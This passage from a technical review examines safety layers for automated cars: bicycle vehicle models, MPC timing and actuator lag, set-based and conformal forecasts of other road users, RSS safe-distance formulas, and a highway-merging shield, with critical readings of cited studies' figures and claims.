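The rule adds almost no computing time, but the planner needs a value for $\mu$. Polack and colleagues set it to 1 for a simulated track and left slippery roads for later work. They also enforce the limit with a penalty, so the planner can exceed it when other terms in its objective are large enough, despite the word "guaranteeing" in the paper's title. Their braking limit of 8 m/s² does not depend on $\mu$, so on the ice the planner would calculate a stopping distance of 25 metres from 20 metres per second, while the car would need 102.

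### Adding tyre forces

Tyres slip sideways long before they lose their grip. A rolling tyre produces a sideways force only when it points slightly away from its direction of travel. The dynamic bicycle model includes this effect by treating the sideways speed $v_y$ and the yaw rate $r$ as states of their own:

$$\begin{aligned}
m(\dot v_y + v_x r) &= F_f\cos\delta + F_r, \\
I_z\,\dot r &= l_f F_f\cos\delta - l_r F_r.
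\end{aligned}$$

Here $v_x$ is the forward speed, $m$ the mass, and $I_z$ the yaw inertia, which measures how strongly the car resists a change in its turning rate. The sideways forces at the front and rear axles are $F_f$ and $F_r$. In the version with linear tyres, each force is proportional to the angle, $\alpha_f$ or $\alpha_r$, at which that axle's tyres slip:

$$\begin{aligned}
F_f &= C_f\,\alpha_f, & \alpha_f &= \delta - (v_y + r\,l_f)/v_x, \\
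F_r &= C_r\,\alpha_r, & \alpha_r &= (r\,l_r - v_y)/v_x.
\end{aligned}$$

The constants $C_f$ and $C_r$ are the cornering stiffnesses. The linear tyre model has no grip limit either, so this version also forecasts an impossible turn on ice unless the planner adds a friction constraint. Nonlinear tyre models, such as Pacejka's Magic Formula, make the force level off as the tyre nears its grip limit.

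In *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) compared three models with the measured motion of a Nissan Leaf. Every tenth of a second, they started a five-second forecast from the car's true state. They gave each model the steering and speed changes that the driver went on to make, so the errors come from the models, not from guesses about the driver. The table gives the root mean square sideways error in metres.

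| Manoeuvre | Kinematic | Linear tyres | Nonlinear tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 1.5 m/s² lateral | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Circle, 4 m/s² | 1.21 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Circle, 6 m/s² | 2.94 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Slowing from 16 m/s for a roundabout | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

On the circles, the kinematic model predicted a tighter turn than the car made because it leaves out understeer, the tendency of the front tyres to slip more than the rear. The half-friction rule allows up to 4.9 m/s² on a dry road, but at 4 m/s² (second row) the forecast was off by 1.2 metres. That is more than the 0.85 metres on each side of a 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane. The rule is still useful because it leaves the tyres enough grip for a controller to correct the steering along the way, but it does not ensure that the planned steering angles alone would produce the planned path.

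Better forecasts require more measurements. The kinematic model needs only $l_f$ and $l_r$, while a model with linear tyres also needs the mass, the yaw inertia and two tyre stiffnesses. Aertssen and colleagues weighed the Leaf on four scales, estimated the stiffnesses from test drives and took the yaw inertia from a study of a similar car. For the nonlinear model, they also tested the tyres on a bench and fitted about ten parameters to each. They then had to reduce the front tyre's stiffness to 42% of the bench value to match the driving data, which also reflect flex in the steering. The nonlinear model still did worse than the linear one at 6 m/s², where it should have done better. They attribute this to the tyre parameters, including an assumed friction level, and to the lack of steering dynamics in the model. Passengers and luggage would also change several of the measured values.

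Engineers can also fit a correction to the simple model's past errors. *Vehicle Prediction Model for Enhanced MPC Path Tracking in Formula Student Driverless*, a 2026 paper on driverless student racing cars, reports that such a correction cut the kinematic model's median error from 0.445 to 0.186, below the 0.244 of an uncorrected dynamic model. The largest error rose from 2.4 to 4.1, however, and a safety check depends on the largest errors. (The results also list upper quartiles below the medians, which is impossible, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

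### Step length and horizon

A computer advances either model in time steps. The simplest method, forward Euler, takes the rates of change at the start of a step and applies them to the whole step. In the dry-road example, the exact solution gives 1.63 metres of sideways travel after one second. Euler steps of 0.1 seconds give 1.48 metres, and steps of 0.2 seconds give 1.34 metres.

With longer steps, the model thus forecasts a wider turn, and a real car also turns wider than the kinematic model predicts. Kong and colleagues found that the two errors partly cancel. On a winding test track, at an average of 13.8 metres per second, the kinematic model's mean position error after 0.8 seconds was 0.40 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds and 0.33 metres with steps of 0.2 seconds. A model with linear tyres and steps of 0.1 seconds had an error of 0.27 metres. The cancellation helps a path-following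 controller, but it depends on the speed, the bend and the car, so it is an unreliable basis for a safety check. Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the rates of change several times within each step, remove most of the stepping error but not the error from leaving out understeer.

The dynamic model needs shorter time steps at low speed because it computes tyre forces by dividing by $v_x$. With the Leaf's parameters and linear tyres, forward Euler becomes unstable when the step exceeds about 0.19 seconds at 15 metres per second, 0.04 seconds at 3, and 0.013 seconds at 1. At a standstill the equations divide by zero. Aertssen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the divisor at or above 3 metres per second. Kong and colleagues chose the kinematic model partly so that their controller could handle stop-and-go traffic. *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020)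 reworks the dynamic model for low speeds and tests it in a simulated stop-and-go task.

The horizon has to be long enough to show a danger while the car can still avoid it. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds at 8 m/s², and about 10 seconds on ice. Kong's controller forecast 1.6 seconds ahead in eight steps, which was enough to follow a path on an empty test track. Polack and colleagues used a three-second horizon and capped the car's speed so it could always stop within that time. A controller with a terminal safe set can use a shorter horizon, because the forecast only has to reach that set.

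More steps and a more detailed model both lengthen the solving time. If the solver is too slow, the designer has to shorten the horizon or update the plan less often. Solving time also depends heavily on the software. Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, solved the same kinematic problem, with 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, using a standard toolkit and a compiled version. The standard toolkit took 117.6 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100 milliseconds available. The compiled version took 16.3 milliseconds on average and at most 30.6 milliseconds. Fast updates are also possible when the model includes tyre forces. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, ran a nonlinear-tyre model with a 60-step horizon 80 times a second for a miniature car.

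### A filter with a short forecast

Sabaa and Emam mainly studied whether a learned policy can follow a path as well as nonlinear MPC while recovering as much braking energy. They simulated an electric car at up to 8 metres per second and trained the policy with PPO, giving it the path's curvature and reference speed at three points up to 30 metres ahead. On the S-shaped training path, the policy's root mean square sideways error was 0.314 metres, against 0.474 for MPC. MPC recovered 59.9% of the energy spent on driving, and the policy recovered 47.9%.

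The policy's lead in accuracy depends on the path and on how MPC is weighted. On a double lane change and a chicane that were not in the policy's training, MPC was more accurate, with errors of 0.112 and 0.135 metres compared with the policy's 0.197 and 0.189. Even on the training path, one of the 30 alternative MPC weightings that Sabaa and Emam tried reached 0.309 metres and used less net energy than the policy. The policy has a more reliable advantage in computing time, taking 0.4 milliseconds per decision.

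Since the policy has no built-in constraints, Sabaa and Emam added a filter. It tries several steering rates in a short forward simulation of the kinematic model and applies the permitted one closest to the policy's proposal. From 30 ordinary starting positions, the filter made almost no difference, because the policy stayed within the permitted corridor without it. From extreme starts, up to 4.2 metres off the path in a corridor that ended at 4.9 metres, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every violation. They therefore call it a practical filter, not a safety certificate.

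A likely reason is that a short forecast can reveal a problem too late. Suppose the car is travelling at 6 metres per second on a straight section, with its wheels straight but its body pointing 0.2 radians towards the edge. It drifts outwards at 1.2 metres per second. The simulated car has a four-metre wheelbase and can change its steering angle by 0.4 radians per second, so turning back takes about 0.8 seconds and 0.65 metres of room. A 0.3-second forecast shows no violation until the edge is 0.36 metres away, and by then the car will leave the corridor at any steering rate. A longer forecast would help, but steering alone may not have been enough to keep the car inside from some of the extreme starts, and the filter could not brake.

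### From the plan to the wheels

Once an action passes the check, the low-level controller carries it out. The planner and the low-level controller usually run at different rates. Polack and colleagues update the plan 10 times a second and the low-level commands 100 times a second. A PID controller turns the difference between planned and actual speed into torque at the wheels. The steering command is the planned angle plus a correction for errors in the car's heading, which is recalculated at the faster rate. Neither the speed controller nor the steering controller receives information about obstacles.

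At 20 metres per second, the car covers two metres between one plan and the next. The solver takes up part of that interval, so if a plan starts from the last measured position, the car has already passed that point when the plan is ready. Controllers usually correct for this by predicting where the car will be when the plan takes effect and starting the optimisation there.

The steering motor and the brakes add a delay of their own. If a command takes effect 0.2 seconds late, the car travels four metres before anything changes. An emergency stop that should take 25 metres takes 29. In the steering example, the car has moved 1.1 metres sideways after one second instead of the forecast 1.6. Many actuators respond gradually, and a first-order lag is a common model for this:

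$$\dot\delta = \frac{\delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta}{T},$$

where $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the commanded angle and $T$ a time constant. The actuator completes 63% of a change after $T$ seconds and 95% after $3T$. Adding the actual steering angle to the forecast's states lets an MPC take the lag into account.

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, tested what such a model contributes when a policy is learning. They used a one-eighth-scale electric car on a 17-metre indoor track and measured its position with motion capture. From 36 minutes of human driving, they fitted a dynamic bicycle model with one lag for the steering and another for the wheel speed. They trained policies in this simulation with PPO, including one without the two lags, and ran them on the real car without further training. Each driver in the table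 completed 20 laps, and the last column gives the car's distance beyond the track edge, summed over the time it spent there.

| | Fastest lap within the track (s) | Average lap (s) | Off-track measure (m·s per lap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with lags | 5.561 | 5.768 | 0.00216 |
| Policy trained without lags | 6.430 | 6.785 | 0.00118 |
| MPC | 5.639 | 5.804 | 0.00083 |
| Expert human driver | 5.847 | 5.939 | 0.01970 |

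The policy trained with lags learned to begin steering earlier. The policy trained without them steered late and lost about a second per lap, but it also strayed off the track less, perhaps because it was slower. In this test, modeling the actuators therefore made the policy faster but not safer. The MPC used the same vehicle model and started from a predicted state to offset its computing delay. It stayed on the track best, and its average lap was only 0.04 seconds slower than the faster policy's, well within the variation between laps.

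In another of their comparisons, a policy that commanded the wheel speed directly did about as well in simulation as one that commanded its rate of change. On the real car, the policy that commanded speed directly frequently overshot the track edge by more than 20 centimetres and could not complete ten laps without crashing. A safety layer that used this simulation for its forecasts would probably have accepted both policies' actions.

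### Tracking error

Even with a good low-level controller, the car does not follow the planned path exactly. In simulation, Polack and colleagues' car stayed within 0.4 metres of its reference path on a track without obstacles. Kong and colleagues drove a real car along a gently waving path that swung four metres to either side over a length of 100 metres. The average error was 0.41 metres at 10 metres per second and 1.08 metres at 15 metres per second. The faster run required a peak lateral acceleration of about 3.6 m/s², again within the half-friction rule on a dry road.

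A collision check on the plan cannot detect such errors. If the plan passes a parked van with clearance $c$, and the car strays from the plan by up to $e$, the real clearance may be as small as $c - e$. A plan with 0.5 metres of clearance passes the check however far the car later strays. If the car strays 0.4 metres towards the van, it clears it by 0.1 metres; if it strays 1.08 metres, it hits the van. Requiring extra clearance of at least $e$ solves this, but only with a reliable upper limit for $e$.

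Such a limit applies only to the conditions it was based on. When Sabaa and Emam moved their controllers to a simulated car with tyre slip, the errors were moderate at first, at 0.473 metres for the policy without retraining and 0.560 for MPC. When they then started the car at 8 metres per second, both controllers became unstable, with errors far above five metres. Although that speed is ordinary in town, the path's tightest bend had a radius of nine metres, and taking it at 8 metres per second requires a lateral acceleration of about 7 m/s².

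## Forecasting what other road users will do

Aertssen and colleagues could test their vehicle models with a record of what the driver did, but a safety layer has no such record for the car in the next lane. It has to assume what that driver will do, and the result of its check depends heavily on that assumption.

A car driving at 20 metres per second will be 60 metres further on after three seconds if it keeps its speed. If the layer assumes only that the car cannot speed up or brake at more than 8 m/s² and will not reverse, the car could be anywhere between 25 and 96 metres further on. The table lists the usual forecasts, from the weakest assumption about other road users to the strongest.

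| Forecast | What the layer assumes | What it keeps clear of |
|---|---|---|
| Set-based prediction | Others obey physics, and usually some traffic rules | Every position they can reach |
| Agreed worst case | Others stay within agreed limits on braking and acceleration | The worst behaviour within those limits |
| Calibrated region | Traffic resembles the recordings used for calibration | A region that contains the other car in, say, 90% of cases |
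| Several likely paths | A learned predictor has included the path the driver will take | Each path, or the most dangerous ones |
| One path | The car holds its speed, or follows the car ahead by a formula | One position per time step |

A stronger assumption leaves the ego vehicle more room, but real drivers violate it more often.

### Every position another car can reach

Set-based prediction computes the reachable positions step by step. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) uses the recursion

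$$\mathcal R_i = (A\,\mathcal R_{i-1} \oplus B\,\mathcal U) \cap \mathcal X,$$

where $\mathcal R_i$ is the set of states (positions and speeds) the other car could have after $i$ steps. The matrix $A$ carries each earlier state forward, $B\,\mathcal U$ is the effect of every control the driver could apply, and $\oplus$ combines every element of one set with every element of the other. Intersecting with $\mathcal X$ removes inadmissible states, such as speeds above a limit. Widening the positions by the car's outline gives the area it might occupy. The merging planner replaces $\mathcal U$ with a smaller set of controls, which shrinks that area but leaves out some things the driver could physically do.

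Traffic rules also shrink the area. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) computes all reachable space and then removes whatever would be illegal, such as overtaking past a no-passing sign. In the example above, a speed limit of 30 metres per second lowers the upper end from 96 to 84 metres. The smaller area makes it easier to find a safe path, provided that the other driver obeys the rule. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a large language model, explicitly limits its guarantee to behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules.

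The same method can handle road users that the sensors cannot see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) places a possible car in the hidden space, gives it a range of starting states instead of a measured one, and predicts the area it could reach, as for any other road user. In three simulated intersection scenarios, the planner avoided every collision and kept moving.

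### The Munich lane-changing study

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) used set-based prediction to check a learned policy that decides whether to move left, move right or stay in the lane. The policy takes 16 numbers as input: the distance and relative speed of each of six surrounding cars, the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration, and its distance to a goal area along and across the road.

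The safety layer tests every action before the policy chooses:

1. A planner turns the action into a trajectory of up to 2.7 seconds that the car can physically drive.
2. The layer appends full braking to the end. The car never carries out this part, which serves only to test whether the trajectory ends in a state from which the car can remain safe.
3. A tool called SPOT computes the areas the other cars could occupy in each time interval, using physical limits and rules such as no reversing on a highway.
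4. If the ego vehicle's area overlaps with any of these, the layer removes the action from the policy's options.

If no action passes the safety check, an adaptive cruise controller takes over. It keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and earlier work proved it safe for an unlimited time.

Krasowski and colleagues took their traffic from 5.1 hours of highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. For each task, they deleted one car from a recording, and the policy had to drive from that car's starting point to its final position roughly 12.5 seconds later. They trained two kinds of network on 80% of the scenarios and tested them on the rest.

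| | Collided | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Network with memory, no layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Network without memory, no layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Network with memory, layer on | 0% | 87.5% |
| Network without memory, layer on | 0% | 75.4% |

Krasowski and colleagues call the goal-reaching ability with the layer comparable to that without it, which understates a drop of 22 percentage points. But the layer may not account for all of that drop. Policies trained without the layer and tested with it reached the goal in 87% of scenarios and caused no collisions. Policies trained with the layer collided in 23% and 27% of scenarios once it was removed.

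The zeros in the table cover only collisions that the ego vehicle caused. Recorded cars replay their original paths and cannot brake for the ego vehicle, so the group excluded collisions such as another car hitting it from behind. This is reasonable, but the study therefore cannot show how real drivers behind the ego vehicle would cope with the layer's interventions. The traffic was also light. Human drivers changed lanes about once in ten recordings, and the mean speeds of all the policies were almost identical to theirs.

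Krasowski and colleagues found that in dense traffic the car drives more cautiously than people do, because the predicted areas leave it little free space. They also warn that if the physical limits used in the prediction are too wide, the car loses room unnecessarily, and if they are too narrow, another car can leave its predicted area and the guarantee no longer applies.

A training step took 5.46 seconds with the checking layer, about 49 times as long as the 0.112 seconds it took without the layer. Training with the layer needed only a third as many steps, so the total computing time was 16 times as long.

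### An agreed worst case

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a different kind of limit. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from the legal duty of care, under which drivers must allow for reasonable mistakes by others but not for everything physically possible. For a car following another in the same lane, RSS assumes that the leader may suddenly brake at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The follower may still be accelerating, at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$, during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. With $v_r$ the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car, the smallest safe gap is

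$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+ ,$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. Comparing only the stopping points is enough, because once the two cars have reached equal speeds, the gap can only shrink until both stand still.

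Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs $21^2/8 \approx 55.1$ metres to stop, while the leader stops within $20^2/16 = 25$ metres. The safe gap is therefore about 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

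The proof that the follower never hits the leader is by induction over dangerous periods, each of which begins when the gap drops below $d_{\min}$. The follower then has $\rho$ seconds to react, after which it must brake until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. The formula for $d_{\min}$ leaves exactly enough room for this, so each dangerous period ends without a collision and the next one starts from a safe gap. The proof fails if the leader brakes harder than the formula assumes. RSS also does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded on all sides on a highway cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it.

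The chosen limits matter more than the formula:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The leader could stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The leader brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 15.4 m |
| The ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |

Krasowski and colleagues used nearly the same formula both in their reward and to measure whether cars kept a safe distance, but they assumed a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking of 11.5 m/s² for both cars. When the cars travel at the same speed, the braking terms cancel, so the safe gap at 20 metres per second is 6.4 metres. That is less than a sixth of the gap in the RSS example, and far too little if the leader brakes twice as hard as the ego vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the reaction time and braking values, because these determine what every driver may assume about the others.

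### A later Munich layer for steering and acceleration

The lane-changing layer could only permit or forbid whole manoeuvres. In *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, Wang (2022), one of its inventors, built a layer for a policy that outputs acceleration and yaw rate directly. It looks for the permitted controls $u$ closest to the policy's proposal $u_{\text{RL}}$:

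$$\min_u \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{RL}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i \ge -\gamma_i h_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Each $h_i$ is a safety margin, for instance the gap to the car ahead minus the safe distance. The condition makes $h_i$ a control barrier function and limits how fast the margin may shrink. With $\gamma = 3$ per second, Wang's default, a margin of 10 metres may shrink at up to 30 metres per second, a margin of one metre at up to 3 metres per second, and a margin of zero not at all. The layer computes the other cars' contribution to $\dot h_i$ from worst-case behaviour. It does not simulate several seconds ahead, so the safe distance has to account for what may happen later. Wang simplified that distance by assuming zero reaction time and equal braking limits for the two cars.

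When other drivers break the rules, for example by cutting in too closely, there may be no control that satisfies all the conditions. The layer first stops requiring the full safe distance to the car behind and requires only that the two cars not collide. If that is not enough, it allows more time to restore the other margins. Wang acknowledges that the worst case assumed for sideways movement is not formally correct.

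The tests used highD scenarios of 40 seconds, about 900 of them, and SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other cars react.

| | highD: collided / reached goal | SUMO: collided / reached goal |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 3.07% / 83.4% | 0.89% / 88.0% |
| Layer on | 0% / 93.2% | 0% / 68.8% |
| Layer on, trained with a penalty for corrections | 0% / 88.1% | 0% / 82.4% |

A true collision rate of about one in 300 could still produce no collisions in 900 scenarios. Another claim in the paper's abstract is that the protected policy reaches its goal as often as an unprotected one. That holds for the recordings, but in reactive traffic the rate of reaching the goal fell by 19 points. The penalty for corrections recovered most of the loss, so the policy had probably come to rely on the layer in ways that did not work in the simulator.

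### When no gap is safe enough

A car that guards against everything others might do can end up never moving, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. This can easily happen when merging onto a highway. In the heaviest traffic that Lubars and colleagues simulated, the gaps were at most 9 metres at a speed of 7 metres per second. With the braking limits from the example, RSS requires 8.7 metres at that speed. To merge between two cars, the ego vehicle needs this distance both in front and behind, plus about five metres for itself, or about 22 metres in all. No gap was that large, so the car would wait on the ramp until the traffic thinned out. The learned policy in that study could merge because other drivers made room.

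Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same objection to a rule that would allow a lane change only if nobody else had to adjust. They consider this a valid reading of "careful", but one that would block traffic. They propose agreeing on milder worst cases, which frees up space but means that more real behaviour falls outside what was agreed.

Checking a shorter stretch of the future also helps. The Munich lane-changing layer checks only that the car can still brake safely after 2.7 seconds, not that the manoeuvre will stay safe all the way to the goal, and it can then check again. *SanDRA* uses the predictions at both ends of the table. The most likely paths of other cars help it discard decisions that would break traffic rules, and the set-based prediction determines which areas are off limits. However, none of these methods creates a gap in very dense traffic, where the car has to rely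 on other drivers to do something probable but not certain.

### Likely paths and how wrong they are

In the simplest forecast, every car keeps its speed and heading. The merging shield in the next section predicts that other cars will keep a constant speed. A car-following model is slightly more detailed because it slows a car as it approaches the one ahead. Learned predictors usually return several possible paths, such as going straight and turning left. None of these forecasts comes with a limit on its error.

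*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measured the error of forecasts that assume constant speed and heading on 49,787 real trajectories from nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. After six seconds, the median error was 9.4 metres, and a tenth of the errors exceeded 23.8 metres.

Conformal prediction turns such a record of errors into a region. Collect $K$ past forecasts, compute the error of each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate $\delta$, take as the radius $C$ the error in position

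$$k = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil .$$

With 1,000 forecasts and $\delta = 0.1$, $C$ is the 901st smallest error. A circle of radius $C$ around the next forecast then contains the true position with probability at least 90%. An MPC can use this by keeping the ego vehicle a further $C$ metres away from each predicted position. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the predictor is, although a bad predictor produces a large $C$. It requires only that the new case and the old ones be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

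For the nuScenes forecasts, the calibrated region has a radius of about one metre at half a second and about 24 metres at six seconds. The six-second circle is about 48 metres across, far wider than a highway. Over long horizons, a calibrated region around a crude forecast can therefore keep a car from moving just as a worst-case set can.

Making better use of several predicted paths can make the margins much smaller. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, calibrate the ego vehicle's clearance on the plan it has selected. They compare the predicted clearance with the clearance in the recorded traffic, then subtract a correction large enough to hold in 90% of driving sessions. On 300 sessions from the nuPlan dataset, with four-second plans, a single predicted future required a correction of 1.43 metres.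 Using the average of the worst sampled futures instead reduced the correction to 0.03 metres, because that forecast was already pessimistic in the dangerous cases. The share of plans certified to have no overlap with another car rose from 68.7% to 87.3%. The certified clearance held in 93.3% to 96.7% of test cases.

A failure rate of 10% is far too high for a road vehicle, but the formula requires more examples for lower rates. If $k$ is larger than $K$, there is no error to pick and the radius becomes infinite. A failure rate of one in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 exchangeable examples.

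The 90% coverage may also hold only for single steps, not for a whole episode. If each step is covered with probability 0.9 and the steps are independent, the chance that 20 steps are all covered is 12%. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of simulated car following, reports 184 cases in which an episode contained a violation even though one-step coverage reached 90%. More than 97% of the excess errors came while the lead car was accelerating or braking, which is when the forecast matters. When episodes grew from 100 to 500 steps, the share without a violation fell from 97.5% to 80% with a fixed conformal margin and from 100% to 87.5% with an adaptive one, while it stayed at 98.3% with a robust barrier-function filter.

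### Do the regions hold when traffic changes?

Exchangeability fails when the car meets traffic unlike its calibration data, but some differences barely affect the forecast errors. In the nuScenes study, the 90th-percentile error was nearly the same in Boston and Singapore, at 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. However, a region calibrated on cars driving straight contained only 66.9% of turning cars. Restoring 90% coverage required a radius of 30 to 37 metres instead of 20, and the user had to specify in advance how large a change to expect.

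A change in traffic after calibration can also make the regions too large. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated on nuScenes traffic slower than 5 metres per second and tested on faster traffic. Coverage was 99.8% against a target of 90%. The paper presents this as robustness and argues that the guarantee needs exchangeability but not identical distributions. This is wrong, because exchangeable quantities always have the same distribution. The theorem therefore does not cover this test, and coverage could as easily have fallen below the target, as it did for turning cars. A sensible precaution is to examine different situations separately, as *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) does for lane changes, intersections and roundabouts.

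*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to adjust the regions while the car is driving. Its score is the largest scaled error over all cars, times and forecast steps, so a single region size covers the whole run. The car measures a feature of the current traffic, which in the paper's test is the average sideways speed of the other cars. A generative model then produces synthetic forecast errors for that kind of traffic, and the method adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

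They tested this in a two-lane simulation with two other road users, in ten environments that differed increasingly from the calibration data. With regions calibrated once, a car that planned at the start and never replanned often violated its safety distance. Replanning at every step prevented many of these violations, even where the regions no longer held. The adjusted regions kept their 90% coverage in all ten environments, with almost no violations. However, the safety theorem assumes that the MPC finds a permitted plan at every step, an assumption that fails when a car freezes. Speed is also an obstacle, because Rahaman and colleagues report computing times below 0.5 seconds per step, while the simulated car acts every 0.125 seconds.

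### Forecasting the kind of traffic

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, applied conformal prediction to forecasts of a simulated drive's "context" rather than to positions. The context is a short list of learned numbers meant to capture properties such as traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers. One network infers the context from the first moments of a drive, and another forecasts the contexts of later drives. Conformal calibration puts an ellipsoid around each forecast. A third network predicts a deliberately low value for future clearance, given the context.

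An MPC-style filter then simulates control sequences with a kinematic bicycle model and keeps those with enough predicted clearance in the worst context within the ellipsoid. From these, it picks the one with the best progress and smoothness. If none qualifies, the car falls back on a cautious action such as braking in its lane.

The main test was highway merging, with two learning algorithms. Without the filter, the collision rate rose from about 5.5% when the context never changed to between 16.6% and 19.1% when it had an even chance of changing after every drive. With the filter it stayed below 1% throughout. Tomashevskiy also removed parts of the method, at a 30% chance of change:

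| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety filter | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint depends on the current context | 2.74% |
| Context forecast added | 2.03% |
| Conformal calibration added | 0.21% |

Forecasting the context contributed little in this comparison, while calibration removed most of the remaining collisions. It is unclear whether the calibration itself mattered or whether any extra margin would have had the same effect. Tomashevskiy leaves measuring the ellipsoids' actual coverage to future work.

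The results for other road layouts need checking because the highway and merging layouts may have been swapped. The averages printed for the highway layout, 11.76% without the filter and 0.34% with it, exactly match the averages of the main merging results, while the row labelled merging lists 14.76% and 1.88%.

The accompanying theorem gives a probability of at least $1-\alpha-nq$ that the clearance holds for $n$ steps. Here $\alpha$ is the chance that the context lies outside its ellipsoid, and $q$ is the chance that the clearance prediction is too high at a given step. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $q = 0.01$ and ten steps, this lower bound is 85%. Over 100 steps, the paper's upper bound on the probability of a violation is 1.05, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem assumes that the clearance predictions are reliable in every context within the ellipsoid and that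 the filter finds a permitted plan.

### Other drivers respond to the ego vehicle

All the calibrated regions so far assume that other drivers' behaviour can be measured beforehand. But adding a safety margin changes how the ego vehicle drives, and other drivers react to that change, so the calibration data then describe traffic around a vehicle that drove differently.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated small vehicles that cross a circular area and use MPC to avoid each other. They recorded runs without safety margins, used the prediction errors to calibrate regions meant to contain a vehicle's true position, and then turned on margins based on those regions. With two vehicles, only one of which used the regions, the margins were much too wide. The true position fell outside the regions in 0.3% of predictions, although the design allowed 15%. No run ended in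 a collision, but only 90.5% succeeded, partly because the vehicles deadlocked. With three vehicles, all using regions, the regions were too small, and 40.4% of positions fell outside them, against a target of 10%.

Their solution is to repeat the process. After each calibration, they run the vehicles with the new margins, then use the data from those runs to retrain the predictor and recalibrate the regions. After four rounds, 97% of runs succeeded in both settings. With three vehicles, the share of positions outside the regions fell to 7.1%, and collisions fell from 2.33% to zero. With two vehicles, collisions rose slightly, from none to 1.5%, but there were fewer deadlocks.

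The rounds are guaranteed to converge only if each change in the margins causes a smaller change in the next margins. Binny and Dixit prove this under smoothness assumptions on the MPC and the calibration, but a sudden switch from "go first" to "give way" would violate them. In the three-vehicle test, a version that recalibrated without retraining the predictor met the stopping rule after four rounds, but its regions began to change again when the rounds continued. On a real road, each round would also require new driving data from people whose habits may change as they get used to automated cars.

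## Checking a manoeuvre before it is carried out: a highway merging system

The ramp-merging system that Li and colleagues published in 2025 uses forecasts of the ego vehicle and of the surrounding traffic in a shield. Twice a second, its policy chooses left, right, accelerate, decelerate or idle, and each choice goes through these steps:

1. An MPC simulates the proposed action, forecasting the ego vehicle's path over ten steps.
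2. The shield takes the ego vehicle's forecast position at step five and compares it with the other cars, which it assumes will keep their speed.
3. If the comparison fails, the shield substitutes a different action according to a fixed rule.
4. The MPC runs a second time, now with the action that came out of the shield, and the car carries out the first steering and acceleration values.

Li and colleagues do not say how long a forecast step lasts. If it is 0.1 seconds, like their simulator's steps, the forecast covers one second and the check looks half a second ahead, to when the policy makes its next decision.

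| Proposed action | The shield replaces it if | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Left | the forecast position lies on a stretch of road that another car covers during the ten steps | Decelerate |
| Right | the ego vehicle has already merged | Idle |
| Accelerate or idle | the forecast position is within a set distance of a car alongside in the target lane | Decelerate |

Only the rule for moving left tests directly for a collision. The rule for moving right keeps the car in the lane it has just joined, and the rule for accelerating or idling keeps it from running beside another car until the ramp ends. A proposal to decelerate always passes.

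### Gaps in the collision check

For a move left, the shield checks the ego vehicle at a single moment but the other car over the whole forecast. It also treats both cars as points along the road, ignoring their length. As a result, it can accept a dangerous merge.

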